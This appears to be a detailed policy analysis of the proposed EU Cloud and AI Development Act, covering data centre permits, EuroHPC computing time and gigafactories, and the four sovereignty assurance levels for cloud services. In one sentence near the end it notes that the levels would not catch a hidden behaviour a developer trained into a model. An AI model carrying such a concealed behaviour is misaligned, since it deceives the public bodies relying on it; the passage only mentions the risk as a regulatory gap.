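The status itself guarantees few benefits. Under Article 14, a project would lose "all rights connected to that status" if the Commission withdrew the designation, but the article doesn't list any rights. The benefits are in the preamble, which says that Member States may support strategic projects within the EU's state aid rules and that the projects should receive support from EU programmes if they meet the programmes' own conditions. Projects that qualify should also get a "competitiveness seal", a quality label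 under the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. The Act allocates no money to strategic projects. In its impact assessment, the Commission describes this measure as "only declarative" and uses an invented amount for modelling.

The status would not speed up permits either. Article 13 applies the 12-month limit only to projects in acceleration zones, whether or not the Commission has selected them. Markeviciute writes that strategic projects would benefit from the limit wherever they are, and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) mentions possible priority in administrative procedures. The confusion is understandable, because the Act uses "strategic project" in two senses. Every data centre in a zone would be one for environmental assessments, but only those the Commission selects would be strategic projects under Article 14.

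### Water, power and public participation

Residents and local authorities objected to data centres long before the Act, and some of their objections, including water use, also apply to the zones. The European Commission estimates that a data centre with evaporative cooling, which removes heat by letting water evaporate, can use up to 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 100 MW project would use 2.55 billion litres a year, or about 7 million litres a day. In a dry region, this could compete with household and farm use.

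The Commission replies that water is not a systematic obstacle to investment in Europe and that operators can use other cooling methods, though these often use more electricity. This addresses the concerns of investors better than those of a town with a falling water table. The Act would offer some protection, because any environmental assessment required for a local development plan would have to cover relevant effects on rivers, lakes and groundwater. But it doesn't limit water use or require operators to avoid drinking water. EUDCA has asked for access to non-potable water for cooling, so a requirement to use it where available might meet less resistance than other conditions.

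Power raises a more direct conflict, because data centres compete with other users for grid capacity. In Ireland, interest groups have complained that housing projects face growing delays in getting electricity, and Amsterdam and at least one other Dutch municipality have imposed moratoriums on data centres. The Act relies on advance planning, through the energy analysis and the choice of sites with enough capacity. A well-planned zone could move data centres away from strained parts of the grid. But the Act doesn't settle who has priority when capacity runs short. If national law gives priority to projects of the highest significance, data centres in a zone would get it too, which could make it harder for a municipality to favour housing.

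The baseline permit also changes when the public can influence a decision. At present, residents can usually respond to plans for a particular building. In a zone, authorities would carry out much of the assessment before anyone knew which company would build there, how large the data centre would be or how it would be cooled. The main decision might already be final by the time residents learned these details. Article 10 requires governments to involve local authorities and network operators when choosing a zone, but it doesn't mention residents or environmental groups. The information point's tasks could include informing the public, "with the aim of increasing public acceptance" of the project.

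Authorities would still have to consult the public, because the Act would keep the existing EU directive on assessing plans in place while combining its assessments with those on protected habitats. An early debate about a whole zone may even give residents more influence over where data centres go. For that to work, people would need to know the maximum size, water use and power demand that the baseline permit would allow, but the Act does not require authorities to publish these before granting the permit. The United States has gone further than the Act would, with a federal executive order that, according to the Commission, lowers environmental protections for data centres as well as speeding up permits.

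In the Commission's consultation, 72% of public authorities supported clear EU-level requirements for environmental compliance. The common indicators in Article 11 only partly meet this demand because they have no minimum values.

### What the data centre industry wants

The industry got much of what it had asked for. Before the proposal, the technology association CCIA Europe (2025) had called for simpler data centre permits and changes to zoning rules. Of the 30 data centre operators that answered the Commission's consultation on these measures, 97% supported faster approval for strategic or critical projects and 83% supported a one-stop shop for permits. EUDCA welcomed the zones and information points, but asked for clearer timelines for each phase of the permit procedure. Article 13 sets only an overall limit, so an authority could spend eleven months on an environmental question and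 leave one month for everything else. Separate deadlines would reveal such delays earlier, but they would also make the procedure more rigid, and EU legislators might struggle to fit one set of phases to 27 national systems.

EUDCA also suggests expert taskforces to help authorities with permits. This is sensible, especially for small municipalities that rarely deal with data centres, because a deadline doesn't give an authority more staff. The Commission's impact assessment included an EU-level hub to give governments technical help designing zones, but Articles 10 to 14 do not provide for one.

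EUDCA considers access to funding and state aid a key factor for strategic projects, and 73% of the operators in the consultation supported tax incentives for sustainable technologies. The Act leaves these measures to national governments and future EU budgets. Governments with more money could therefore offer more support, which may draw projects to the countries that already have the most data centres. EUDCA also requests investment in the grid, which is mostly a matter for the European Grids Package and the grid operators.

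Critics and the industry disagree about the administrative burden. Markeviciute argues that new compliance duties for governments and operators could make the 12-month limit meaningless, since construction is slow anyway and only a handful of specialised builders have the necessary certifications. EUDCA expects the sustainability rules to have the opposite effect, because many operators already report the same indicators under the energy efficiency rules. EUDCA has the better argument on reporting, as Article 11 adds no new indicators. But Markeviciute is right about construction, because a shorter permit procedure would not increase the number of qualified builders. If many zones opened at once, developers would have to compete for the same few firms.

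## Support for European AI development and computing time

Title II of the Act (Articles 3 to 9) would support the development of cloud and AI technology through the Cloud Leadership Initiative, the AI Leadership Initiative, and time on publicly funded supercomputers for a few AI projects. More data centres alone would not give Europe its own AI models, because the companies that rent the servers decide what to run on them.

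### Eight objectives and eight grand challenges

Article 3 gives the two initiatives eight "operational objectives". Two concern infrastructure: more efficient data centres, and European "cloud stacks", meaning all the layers of hardware and software a cloud service needs. Four concern AI technology: frontier AI (the most capable general models); physical AI for robots, drones and vehicles; industrial AI for sectors such as manufacturing; and platforms for AI agents, which use tools to pursue goals with some autonomy. The last two aim to get the results used in public services and by smaller companies and local authorities.

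The Commission and Member States would pursue these objectives through "grand challenges", which are large cross-sector projects. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out eight of them.

| Grand challenge | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1. Data centres | An average PUE of 1.15, server utilisation close to 50%, better security |
| 2. Cloud stacks | Complete European hardware and software, including AI servers with chips designed and made in the EU |
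| 3. Frontier AI | New models that combine text, images and other data, reason better and can act on a user's behalf |
| 4. Physical AI | Machines that move and handle objects safely in unpredictable surroundings |
| 5. Industrial AI | Models for particular industries, tested in real conditions before wide use |
| 6. Cooperative industrial models | Models that several companies train together without revealing their data to each other |
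| 7. AI agents platform | Software for running and coordinating many agents securely |
| 8. Public sector AI | Shared models for healthcare, administration, law and crisis management |

The sixth challenge may suit Europe best. One method the Commission suggests is federated training, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own machines and shares only the resulting changes. Aircraft makers or drug companies could then train a shared model without handing over their data. Europe has many such companies, and a foreign AI laboratory can't easily buy what they know.

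Only the first challenge has numerical targets, and neither target has a deadline. The PUE target is also less ambitious than the 1.12 that the Commission hopes to reach by 2036. For the other seven challenges, nobody could say afterwards whether a project had succeeded. A frontier AI project, for example, could produce a model well behind the best ones and still count as meeting the challenge.

The range of aims is also a problem. The same initiatives would cover cooling systems, robots and hospital software, and the Act sets aside no budget for them. The Commission defends this as an "ecosystem approach". It has a point, since a European model that ran only on American cloud services would leave much of the dependence in place. But frontier AI is expensive, and an eighth of a modest budget may achieve nothing there, while the same money could pay for a lot of industrial AI. The Commission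 could later change the list through a delegated act to drop challenges that weren't working.

### What would count as a frontier AI project

The Act defines frontier AI as models that can handle many kinds of task and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art", along with systems built on such models. A system that only predicts the structure of proteins would not qualify, however good it was. The standard rises with the state of the art, and probably has to, because a fixed one would soon be out of date. But the Act does not specify how close a model must come, so the Commission would have to judge.

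The reference to systems creates a loophole. A product that a European company built on an American model could count as a frontier AI system under the Act. Articles 8 and 9 do not require the underlying model to be European, although the Commission could reject the project because the preamble gives reducing dependence on foreign technology as a purpose.

To become a "frontier AI priority project", a project would have to respond to an open call, support the third grand challenge and meet three conditions:

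1. It is a pioneering project that focuses on supporting and scaling up frontier AI.
2. A European digital infrastructure consortium (a legal body that Member States form to run a digital project together) or another legal entity eligible for EU funding carries it out, with at least three Member States taking part.
3. Those Member States pool computing time and other resources for the project.

Even then, the Commission "may" recognise the project but would not have to.

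Mistral AI could not qualify on its own under these conditions, because three governments would have to join the project and contribute to it. That would stop one country from using EU computing time to build up its national champion. The process could also be slow, because AI companies release new models every few months and three governments may need longer than that to agree on who contributes what. There is no minimum contribution, so the governments could meet the third condition with a token amount.

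### How the matching rule would work

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Under Article 9, the EU would have to at least match the computing time that Member States contribute to a frontier AI priority project, as far as the EU's share of EuroHPC time allows. For industrial, physical and public sector AI projects, the EU and Member States would only have to "endeavour" to provide enough computing.

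The limit matters more than the promise to match. An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculations, and an accelerator-hour is one such chip running for one hour. A supercomputer with 25,000 accelerators, roughly as many as Europe's largest has, would supply 219 million accelerator-hours a year if it ran without a break. If the EU's share were half, or about 110 million hours, and other users had already booked 80% of that, the EU would have 22 million hours left to give.

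| Member States pool | EU adds | Project gets | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | At least 10 million | At least 20 million | 2,300 accelerators for a year |
| 22 million hours | 22 million | 44 million | 5,000 accelerators for a year |
| 30 million hours | 22 million | 52 million | 5,900 accelerators for a year |
| 60 million hours | 22 million | 82 million | 9,400 accelerators for a year |

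The EU provides at least one hour of computing time for every hour a Member State contributes, up to 22 million contributed hours. It adds nothing for hours beyond that limit, and the governments that contribute the most receive the least EU time per hour contributed.

A second project would make the limit tighter. The preamble refers to matching "on a proportional basis", which could mean that projects share the available hours in proportion to their national contributions, but Article 9 has no rule for this. The preamble would also protect users who already have time on the machines. EuroHPC could get around the shortage by reserving hours for frontier projects well in advance, and the preamble calls for changes to its access policy. But because the matching rule adds no computing time, those hours would have to come from other users, such as climate scientists or small companies.

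### AI factories and gigafactories

Most of the new computing power would come from programmes that do not depend on the Act. The smaller of these, the AI factories, consists of centres attached to EuroHPC supercomputers that support start-ups and other small companies free of charge. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), published in July, lists 19 AI factories and 13 associated "antennas". It also lists Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer, as already deployed, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), published in November, gives its due date as 2027. Germany's JUPITER is running and is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers.

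When complete, each gigafactory would have three to four times as many accelerators as the most powerful AI factories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the call, which opened on 30 July 2026, is for up to seven gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000. Each would start with 25,000 or 40,000. All seven together would have at least 220,000 at first and 600,000 when complete.

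An informal round in 2025 attracted 77 proposals, but the formal call has gone more slowly. In October the Commission moved the original deadline of 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little, because bidders on large tenders often wait until the end. On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the four medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that this was to let governments finish their budgets and commit money, which makes the second delay more revealing than the first. The deadline for the three large sites stayed at 3 December.

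Some bidders are further along than others. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms have formed a consortium with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Spreading the chips across several sites makes it easier to find power but harder to train one large model on all of them, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that the Spanish bid, which includes Telefónica, Santander and the Catalan government, was far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

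EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the gigafactories running within 18 months. The medium-sized sites will now start running in late 2028 at the earliest.

### Who would pay for the gigafactories and who would use them

The headline investment is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and Member States and the rest from private investors. Very little of this money is certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) found that the EU had committed only €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion from the EU and the national money to match it, together about four fifths of the public share, depend on the next long-term budget, which the EU has not adopted.

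The EU would commit to buying computing time once a gigafactory is running, rather than paying for its construction. It would buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating states would have to buy at least as much as the EU. If the infrastructure cost €3 billion, the EU would buy up to €510 million of time. This would give investors some guaranteed income and spare the public from paying for a site that never opens. But the operators would still have to borrow the money up front and find customers for the remaining computing time.

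Those customers could be American. Open Future points out that the tender lets hyperscalers act as anchor customers, and that the services they run in a gigafactory may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. Some in the European AI industry had asked for capacity to be reserved for European users, with prior approval for anyone else. The tender instead requires bidders that rely on a few large customers to present a plan, with deadlines, to bring in more European ones. The success of such plans depends on how many European companies need so much computing, and Open Future doubts that this demand will take the form the EU expects. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, calls the scale a "strategic necessity" in w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*, but that doesn't show who would use the capacity.

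The chips would mostly be American as well, and European processors are a longer-term hope. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

### How this compares with the leading laboratories

In late 2026, the most capable models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no European developer, including Mistral AI, matches them. Computing power is one reason. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would get access to up to one million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but this one agreement covers more of them than all seven gigafactories would have when complete. A gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company,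 reported capital expenditure of about $24 billion for the third quarter of 2025, nearly all of it on servers, data centres and networking, which would have been enough to pay for four or five gigafactories.

The Act's matching rule operates on an even smaller scale. A gigafactory with 100,000 accelerators could supply the 52 million hours in the third row of the example in about 22 days. Even a project given the whole supercomputer for a year would get only as much computing time as that gigafactory could supply in three months. That much computing time is enough for serious research and training specialised models, but probably not for competing with laboratories that also need computing to run experiments and serve their users.

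The EU would have more computing time to match with if the time that EuroHPC buys in gigafactories counted towards the EU's share. Article 9 does not mention gigafactories, and Parliament and Council could settle the point with one sentence. A tenth of the time at a single large site would give the EU 88 million hours a year to match with, four times as much as in the example.

### National strategies and local centres

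Article 7 would require national cloud and AI strategies to cover AI adoption, investment in large computing facilities and access to good data, among other things, as well as data centres. A government that already has an adequate strategy could keep it. Governments would have to reassess their strategies at least every three years. The Commission would monitor the strategies, but Article 7 gives it no power to reject a weak one.

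Each Member State would also have to set up Experience and Acceleration Centres for AI, building on the existing European Digital Innovation Hubs. A small manufacturer or a town council could go to one for advice, staff training or help with testing an AI system. This support is likely to matter more to most European organisations than frontier AI, since they need help using models and have no plans to train one. The Centres' tasks would include connecting their clients with European cloud and AI providers. That could put an adviser in an awkward position when an American product suits the client better, and Article 5 has no rule on whose interest comes first.

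## The four assurance levels for cloud services

The EU has no common standard for public bodies that want to buy cloud services beyond the reach of foreign governments. A seller may call its service "sovereign" because the servers are in Frankfurt or because no foreign company owns it, and the two offer very different protection. The Act, formally the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would grade services at four "Union assurance levels". Under Article 16, a provider would have to reach one of these levels to sell cloud services to public bodies or EU institutions. Simmons & Simmons note that a provider with only private customers would not need one.

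### The dispute over cloud certification

The EU first tried to address cloud sovereignty through cybersecurity certificates. In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to write a European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). Later drafts reserved the top certificate for providers headquartered in the EU and immune to foreign law. France wanted such rules, but free-market governments in northern Europe, including Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark, frustrated its plans for a European cloud industry, according to Propp's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). A March 2024 draft dropped the sovereignty rules. European companies such as Airbus and OVHcloud protested, and the EU had still not adopted the scheme when the Commission proposed the Act. By then, Propp writes, most of the sceptical governments had moved closer to the French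 position.

Since 2022, France's own SecNumCloud certificate has required providers to have their head office in the EU and has limited non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. Fixed limits are easy to check, but they would disqualify a company in which an American pension fund held 30%, even if the fund had no say in management.

The Commission wrote its October 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a €180 million tender to buy cloud services for its own use. The framework scored bids on eight objectives, ranging from ownership to environmental sustainability. Bidders had to reach a minimum on every objective, but above that minimum a good score on one could make up for a poor score on another. The Act would not allow this, because a service would have to meet every criterion of its level.

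The Act also separates technical security from ownership and foreign law, which the EUCS drafts had combined. The certificate would cover only technical security and become one criterion among many, while the Act would contain the rules on ownership and foreign law. A proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which the EU creates such certificates, would deal with risky suppliers of hardware and software. The Commission plans to resume work on the EUCS. It says that the technical work is complete and that adopting the scheme would take much less time than negotiating the Act. However, the scheme stalled because of a dispute, not technical problems, and France would have a reason to reopen that dispute if Parliament and Council weakened the ownership rules in the Act.

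### What each level would require

The criteria are in Annex II, which the Commission published separately from the main text in *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, infrastructure and customer data in the EU; the public body may allow data and infrastructure elsewhere | Subcontractors and staff also in the EU; the public body may make exceptions only for data | As level 2 | As level 3, but no exceptions for sensitive data |
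| Staff and support | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Support only from within the EU; staff with EU citizenship if the public body needs them | All staff EU citizens, with security clearance where needed; no foreign-controlled support firms | As level 3 |
| Ownership and control | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed if the owner cannot use it to restrict the service | No foreign control, except from associated third countries | No foreign control |
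| Exposure to foreign law | No foreign duty to report software flaws before anyone exploits them | Foreign-controlled providers must also prevent foreign access to data and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | As level 2 for providers from associated third countries | The ban on foreign control applies without exception |
| Continuity | Support from outside the EU must not compromise the provider's autonomy | Foreign-controlled providers must prevent foreign disruption; plans for replacing foreign software | As level 2 | As level 3 |
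| Supply chain | Openness about subcontractors | Full list of software components; source code audits of foreign security components; no remote tampering | As level 2 | No foreign control over how the software develops |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | EUCS certificate, grade "substantial" | As level 2 | EUCS certificate, grade "high" |

Each level includes the criteria of all the lower ones, so a service that failed a criterion for level 2 could not qualify for level 3 or 4. Level 4's own criterion on data location covers only data that a risk assessment has identified as sensitive, which is less than level 3 covers. But because the levels are cumulative, a level 4 service would also have to keep other customer data in the EU, unless the public body required otherwise.

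The rule still leaves an apparent conflict over telemetry, the automatic records of how people use a service. From level 2 upwards, one criterion would let a public body allow customer data, including telemetry, to leave the EU. Another criterion at the same levels prohibits any transfer outside the EU of data "generated by using the audited service".

The certificate could also cause problems until the EU adopts the EUCS, because national schemes would apply where they exist, and elsewhere a provider would have to show that it meets the highest standards under EU law. In France, this could mean SecNumCloud, which would bring French ownership limits into level 2 even though Annex II allows foreign control at that level. Annex III, which lists the evidence that auditors should request, also accepts certificates based on an existing European technical specification. That may avoid the problem,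 but Annex II does not include this option.

Foreign control is the criterion that matters most to the market. Unlike SecNumCloud, the Act has no fixed limit on foreign shareholdings. It defines control as decisive influence over a company, directly or through intermediate companies. Auditors would examine every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, along with veto rights, board appointments, loans and very long supply contracts. This should catch an American supplier that dominates a European company without owning much of it. Auditors would also have to use more judgement than under a fixed limit, so two auditors could disagree about the same company.

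Under this test, the service of Solvinity, which hosts part of the Dutch digital identity system, might have qualified for level 3 under Dutch ownership. A sale to the American company Kyndryl would have limited it to level 2 at best, even with the same servers, staff and software. Propp reports that the Dutch government blocked the purchase in 2026, citing the US CLOUD Act.

The rules for subcontractors are looser. At levels 3 and 4, they cover only direct subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information. A European cloud company could therefore probably rent space in an American-owned data centre as long as the landlord had no such access, although the landlord could still cut the power.

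The Commission could change all these criteria through delegated acts and would have to review them at least every 18 months. Some flexibility is necessary because technology changes faster than EU legislation. But the EU treaties allow the Commission to use such acts only for "non-essential elements" of a law, and the ban on foreign control is hard to see as non-essential. Moving that ban into the act's articles would let the Commission update the technical criteria while leaving the political decision on foreign control to Parliament and the Council.

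### Which providers could qualify

| Provider | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company selling directly from the United States | No: not established in the EU | No: same reason | No: same reason, and foreign control | No: same reasons |
| EU subsidiary of a US company | Probably | Possibly, if it can prevent foreign access and disruption | No: foreign control, unless the Commission recognises the United States | No: foreign control |
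| European company running licensed US software | Yes | Yes, if the software supplier allows source code audits | Yes, if the supplier has no control over the company | No: the supplier controls the software |
| Fully European provider | Yes | Yes, if it separates any foreign subsidiary | Yes, on the same condition as at level 2 | Uncertain: foreign companies may control some components |

The answers assume that each provider meets the ordinary security and staffing criteria.

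The Commission's impact assessment concludes that at level 1 "US hyperscalers generally have offers enabling them to meet the corresponding requirements", as Agence Europe reported. The criterion most likely to cause trouble would require a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government that learned of a flaw early could use it to break in. Propp warns that this criterion may conflict with American law on cyber incidents, but American providers could probably give the guarantee, because a duty to report incidents normally begins after an attacker has already exploited the flaw. Chinese-owned providers would find it harder, because China requires companies to report flaws within two days of discovering them.

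From level 2 onwards, a European company that runs American software would need its supplier's cooperation. Auditors would need access to the source code of security-relevant components, and a supplier that regards its code as a trade secret could refuse. The company would also need a tested plan for moving to other software or, if it could find no equivalent, a fallback that kept a minimum service running. These preparations would help protect it against price increases as well as foreign sanctions, but they would make level 2 expensive for smaller companies.

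European ownership does not remove all exposure to foreign law. According to Propp, Canadian prosecutors have ordered OVHcloud to hand over data in a criminal case, and the company acknowledges that it complies with the US CLOUD Act. To limit such exposure, the proposed Act would require European providers to separate themselves from their subsidiaries abroad, which would not be allowed access to European customer data or authority over European staff. But the criterion mentions only subsidiaries, so a European company that served American customers directly could still fall under American jurisdiction. At level 3, that company would not have to prove that it could resist a foreign order, although a foreign-controlled provider must prove this at level 2.

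Even fully European providers may be unable to meet level 4. They would have to show that no foreign company or state has effective control over how their software develops, including the ability to influence maintenance priorities. Kubernetes, an open-source program that many cloud companies use to run applications across servers, began at Google and now belongs to an American foundation. A provider could argue that nobody controls open-source software, since anyone may copy the code and develop their own version. Auditors might reply that few European companies could maintain such a large program alone. Annex II does not settle the question, and the availability of level 4 services may depend on the answer.

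The criteria don't cover hardware, so a provider could reach level 4 with American chips. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future, Irion (2026) objects that hardware and software dependencies are closely connected and wants the Act to assess both. The exclusion is defensible because Europe has no adequate replacement for the most advanced AI chips, and a chip already in a European server is harder to switch off from abroad than a cloud service. But Irion is right about the connection, since Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's software to run AI models efficiently, and the criteria do cover that software. On a strict reading, a European provider could use Nvidia's chips at level 4 but not the software they need to run AI models efficiently.

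This supports part of the objection in ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack*. The think tank accepts the aim of reducing dependence but argues that the highest levels confuse sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, ownership and supply chains. It considers this insulation unrealistic for the cloud and AI services Europe needs most. The argument is strong against level 4 for AI but weaker against level 3, which allows foreign software and which many European companies that sell storage or ordinary computing power could meet.

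### The hyperscalers' sovereign clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell services designed to address European concerns. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. A German company runs it with staff who live in the EU. Microsoft offers to have European personnel supervise remote access to its systems and lets customers keep their own encryption keys. Google supplies its technology to S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales.

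In recital 48, the Commission objects that a foreign government could still reach the data or have the service disrupted. The companies answer that they have reduced both risks to a level customers can accept. Amazon says that, since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or public sector content stored outside the United States. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. These assurances have some value, but Amazon's record covers only the past, and Microsoft could lose in court.

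Amazon's corporate separation might protect data from the US CLOUD Act, which covers data in a company's "possession, custody, or control". If the American parent could not obtain the data from its German subsidiary, an order to the parent might achieve nothing. But the parent owns the subsidiary and can normally replace its directors, so the separation would have to hold even if the parent, under pressure from the US government, wanted to end it.

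Encryption helps only with some services. If a hospital encrypts its archive and keeps the key, the provider can store the files without being able to read them. But an email service has to read messages to search them, and most AI systems need readable text. Some processors can keep data in a protected area while they work on it, which partly solves this problem, but the customer then has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

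At Level 2, Annex II would require a foreign-controlled provider to have measures that "prevent" foreign access and disruption. Under Annex III, which is stricter, auditors should look for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request for customer data, even if the data are encrypted. Customer-held encryption keys would not meet this standard, because the provider could still hand over the encrypted files. EU law already prohibits some compliance with foreign sanctions and with foreign demands for non-personal data, but Propp finds that neither prohibition has been notably effective. A company subject to conflicting laws may choose which one to break by comparing the penalties.

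If recital 48 is right that tailored services cannot escape foreign law, no American-owned provider should pass level 2. Yet the impact assessment expects some non-European companies to qualify there if they demonstrate "the absence of interference by a third country", as quoted by Agence Europe. Irion expects level 2 to leave room for sovereign clouds that involve hyperscalers. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that the technology industry is less confident and regards level 2 as the turning point because its criteria conflict directly with American law. Auditors would in effect settle this disagreement by how literally they read "prevent".

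The Commission estimates that 20% of public sector uses would need level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. It based these figures on discussions with three public authorities, so they are little more than an informed guess. If they are roughly right, how level 2 is interpreted would affect twice as many public sector uses as the explicit ban on foreign control at levels 3 and 4.

Joint ventures offer American companies a way into level 3. In an arrangement like S3NS, a European company controls the provider and the American partner supplies the technology. Under a note in Annex III, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify, apparently at level 3. S3NS passed France's ownership test and received a SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. Mondaq calls joint ventures the realistic route for American providers, because no technical measure can change who owns a company. Auditors would still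 have to check that the supply contract did not give the American partner control by other means.

Such a service could give a French ministry most of Google's features, with a much lower risk that an American court could reach its data. Level 3 would do less to reduce technological dependence, because the European operator would still run its partner's software and need its updates, and part of the revenue would go to the United States in licence fees.

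### Associated third countries

Article 18 would let the Commission open level 3 to providers from particular countries outside the EU. A country would have to meet all six of the article's conditions. The answers below are estimates because the Commission could not make such a decision before the Act exists.

| Condition | United States | United Kingdom | Switzerland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
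| EU decision that personal data are adequately protected there | Partly: only for certified companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, for businesses |
| No control over providers that conflicts with EU limits on access to non-personal data | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| No measures to make providers disrupt services or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept | No | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful |
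| No measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Market open to EU cloud services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalent access to public purchasing of cloud services | Open to dispute | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The second condition allows some foreign access to data. It refers to the EU's Data Act, which accepts a foreign order if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, the foreign legal system must offer certain safeguards, such as proportionate orders and a court that can consider objections based on EU law. The United States has no agreement with the EU on direct requests to providers, and the negotiations have stalled, according to Propp. Britain's difficulty is that its government can secretly order companies to weaken their encryption, as it reportedly ordered Apple to do in 2025.

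For the United States, sanctions are a bigger obstacle than data protection. Propp expects that the sanctions condition could still block American companies, even though the EU has an adequacy decision for the country. The fourth condition, that a country not impede the supply of advanced technology, may be just as hard to meet. Mondaq reports that on 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission proposed the Act, the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable AI models. It would be hard to argue that a country with such powers meets this condition.

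The condition on sanctions, if read literally, could exclude friendly countries too. Britain and Japan can both impose sanctions that the EU has not adopted, and their companies would have to obey them. Switzerland is more likely to meet the condition because it mostly follows United Nations and EU sanctions. The Commission could instead consider only whether sanctions already in force conflict with EU policy. Britain and Japan might then qualify, but the United States would still fail because of its sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court.

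American providers have a better case on public purchasing. The US government grades cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP, and Propp points out that foreign companies can qualify for its highest security level. The EU would exclude American-controlled companies from levels 3 and 4, so the United States is arguably more open on this point.

Recognition alone would not qualify a foreign provider. The provider would still need a company in the EU and the same measures against foreign access and disruption as at level 2, and all staff involved in the service would have to be EU citizens. A Swiss-owned provider in Munich could pass the ownership test under Article 18 but fail because a Swiss engineer maintained the servers. If the Commission wants the exception to work, it will have to relax the citizenship requirement for citizens of recognised countries.

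The decision would also be political. The Commission "may" recognise a country that qualifies, and national governments would vote on the decision in committee. Article 18 does not require the Commission to publish its reasoning. Irion warns that the Commission could recognise a country after the Act's adoption, and wants a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. Publication could also help the Commission resist a trade partner's demand for recognition, because it could point to specific conditions that the country had failed to meet.

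### American AI models on European clouds

Anthropic could not tell its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the June order by disabling both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. Mondaq describes the suspension as exactly the exposure that the sovereignty package is designed to reduce. But the assurance levels would leave much of this risk in place.

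Under recital 10, the levels would apply to the hosting and delivery of an AI system but not to the system or its model. Auditors would examine which company runs the servers, where the data are located and who has access to them, but not who developed the model or who could withdraw it.

Suppose a German ministry wants an AI assistant for drafting letters. If it buys access directly from an American developer, the developer is the cloud provider and would need an EU company and servers in the EU even for level 1. If the ministry instead uses the same model through a European cloud company that runs it on its own servers under licence, the service might qualify for level 3. This would keep the ministry's documents from the American developer. But the US government could still order the developer to stop supplying the model, and the European company might lose its licence or its updates.

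An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would give the ministry more security because the developer could not take back a copy already on a European server. This would be true of both Chinese and American models, and the assurance levels would not distinguish between them. The levels also would not cover other risks in the model, such as political bias or a hidden behaviour that its developer had trained into it.

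From level 2 upwards, providers could not let foreign companies train AI systems on data generated by using the service. Irion points out that the ban does not clearly cover all customer data or stop a provider from training its own AI within the EU. The wording may also allow a hyperscaler's European subsidiary to train AI on the data, because the ban concerns AI systems operated by entities established outside the EU. Annex III goes further by including, as evidence, contracts that limit the use of data to delivering the service. But the list is only indicative, so it can't replace a clear ban in Annex II.

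The exclusion of models is also hard to reconcile with the software criteria. At levels 2 and 3, a provider that uses foreign software must have a plan for replacing it if a foreign state imposes restrictions. A ministry that relied on an American model would have needed such a plan in June. But because recital 10 excludes the model from the service, the provider could argue that it must plan for replacing its database software but not the model.

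Parliament and Council could require providers to have a replacement plan for models without grading the models themselves. That would be a modest change, and providers could comply by testing a second model in advance. Treating models like other software at level 4 would have much larger effects, because the most sensitive public services could use only models whose development no foreign company controls. This would protect them from an order like the one in June, but they would have to give up the most capable models, all of which are American.

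## How a cloud service would be recognised and supervised

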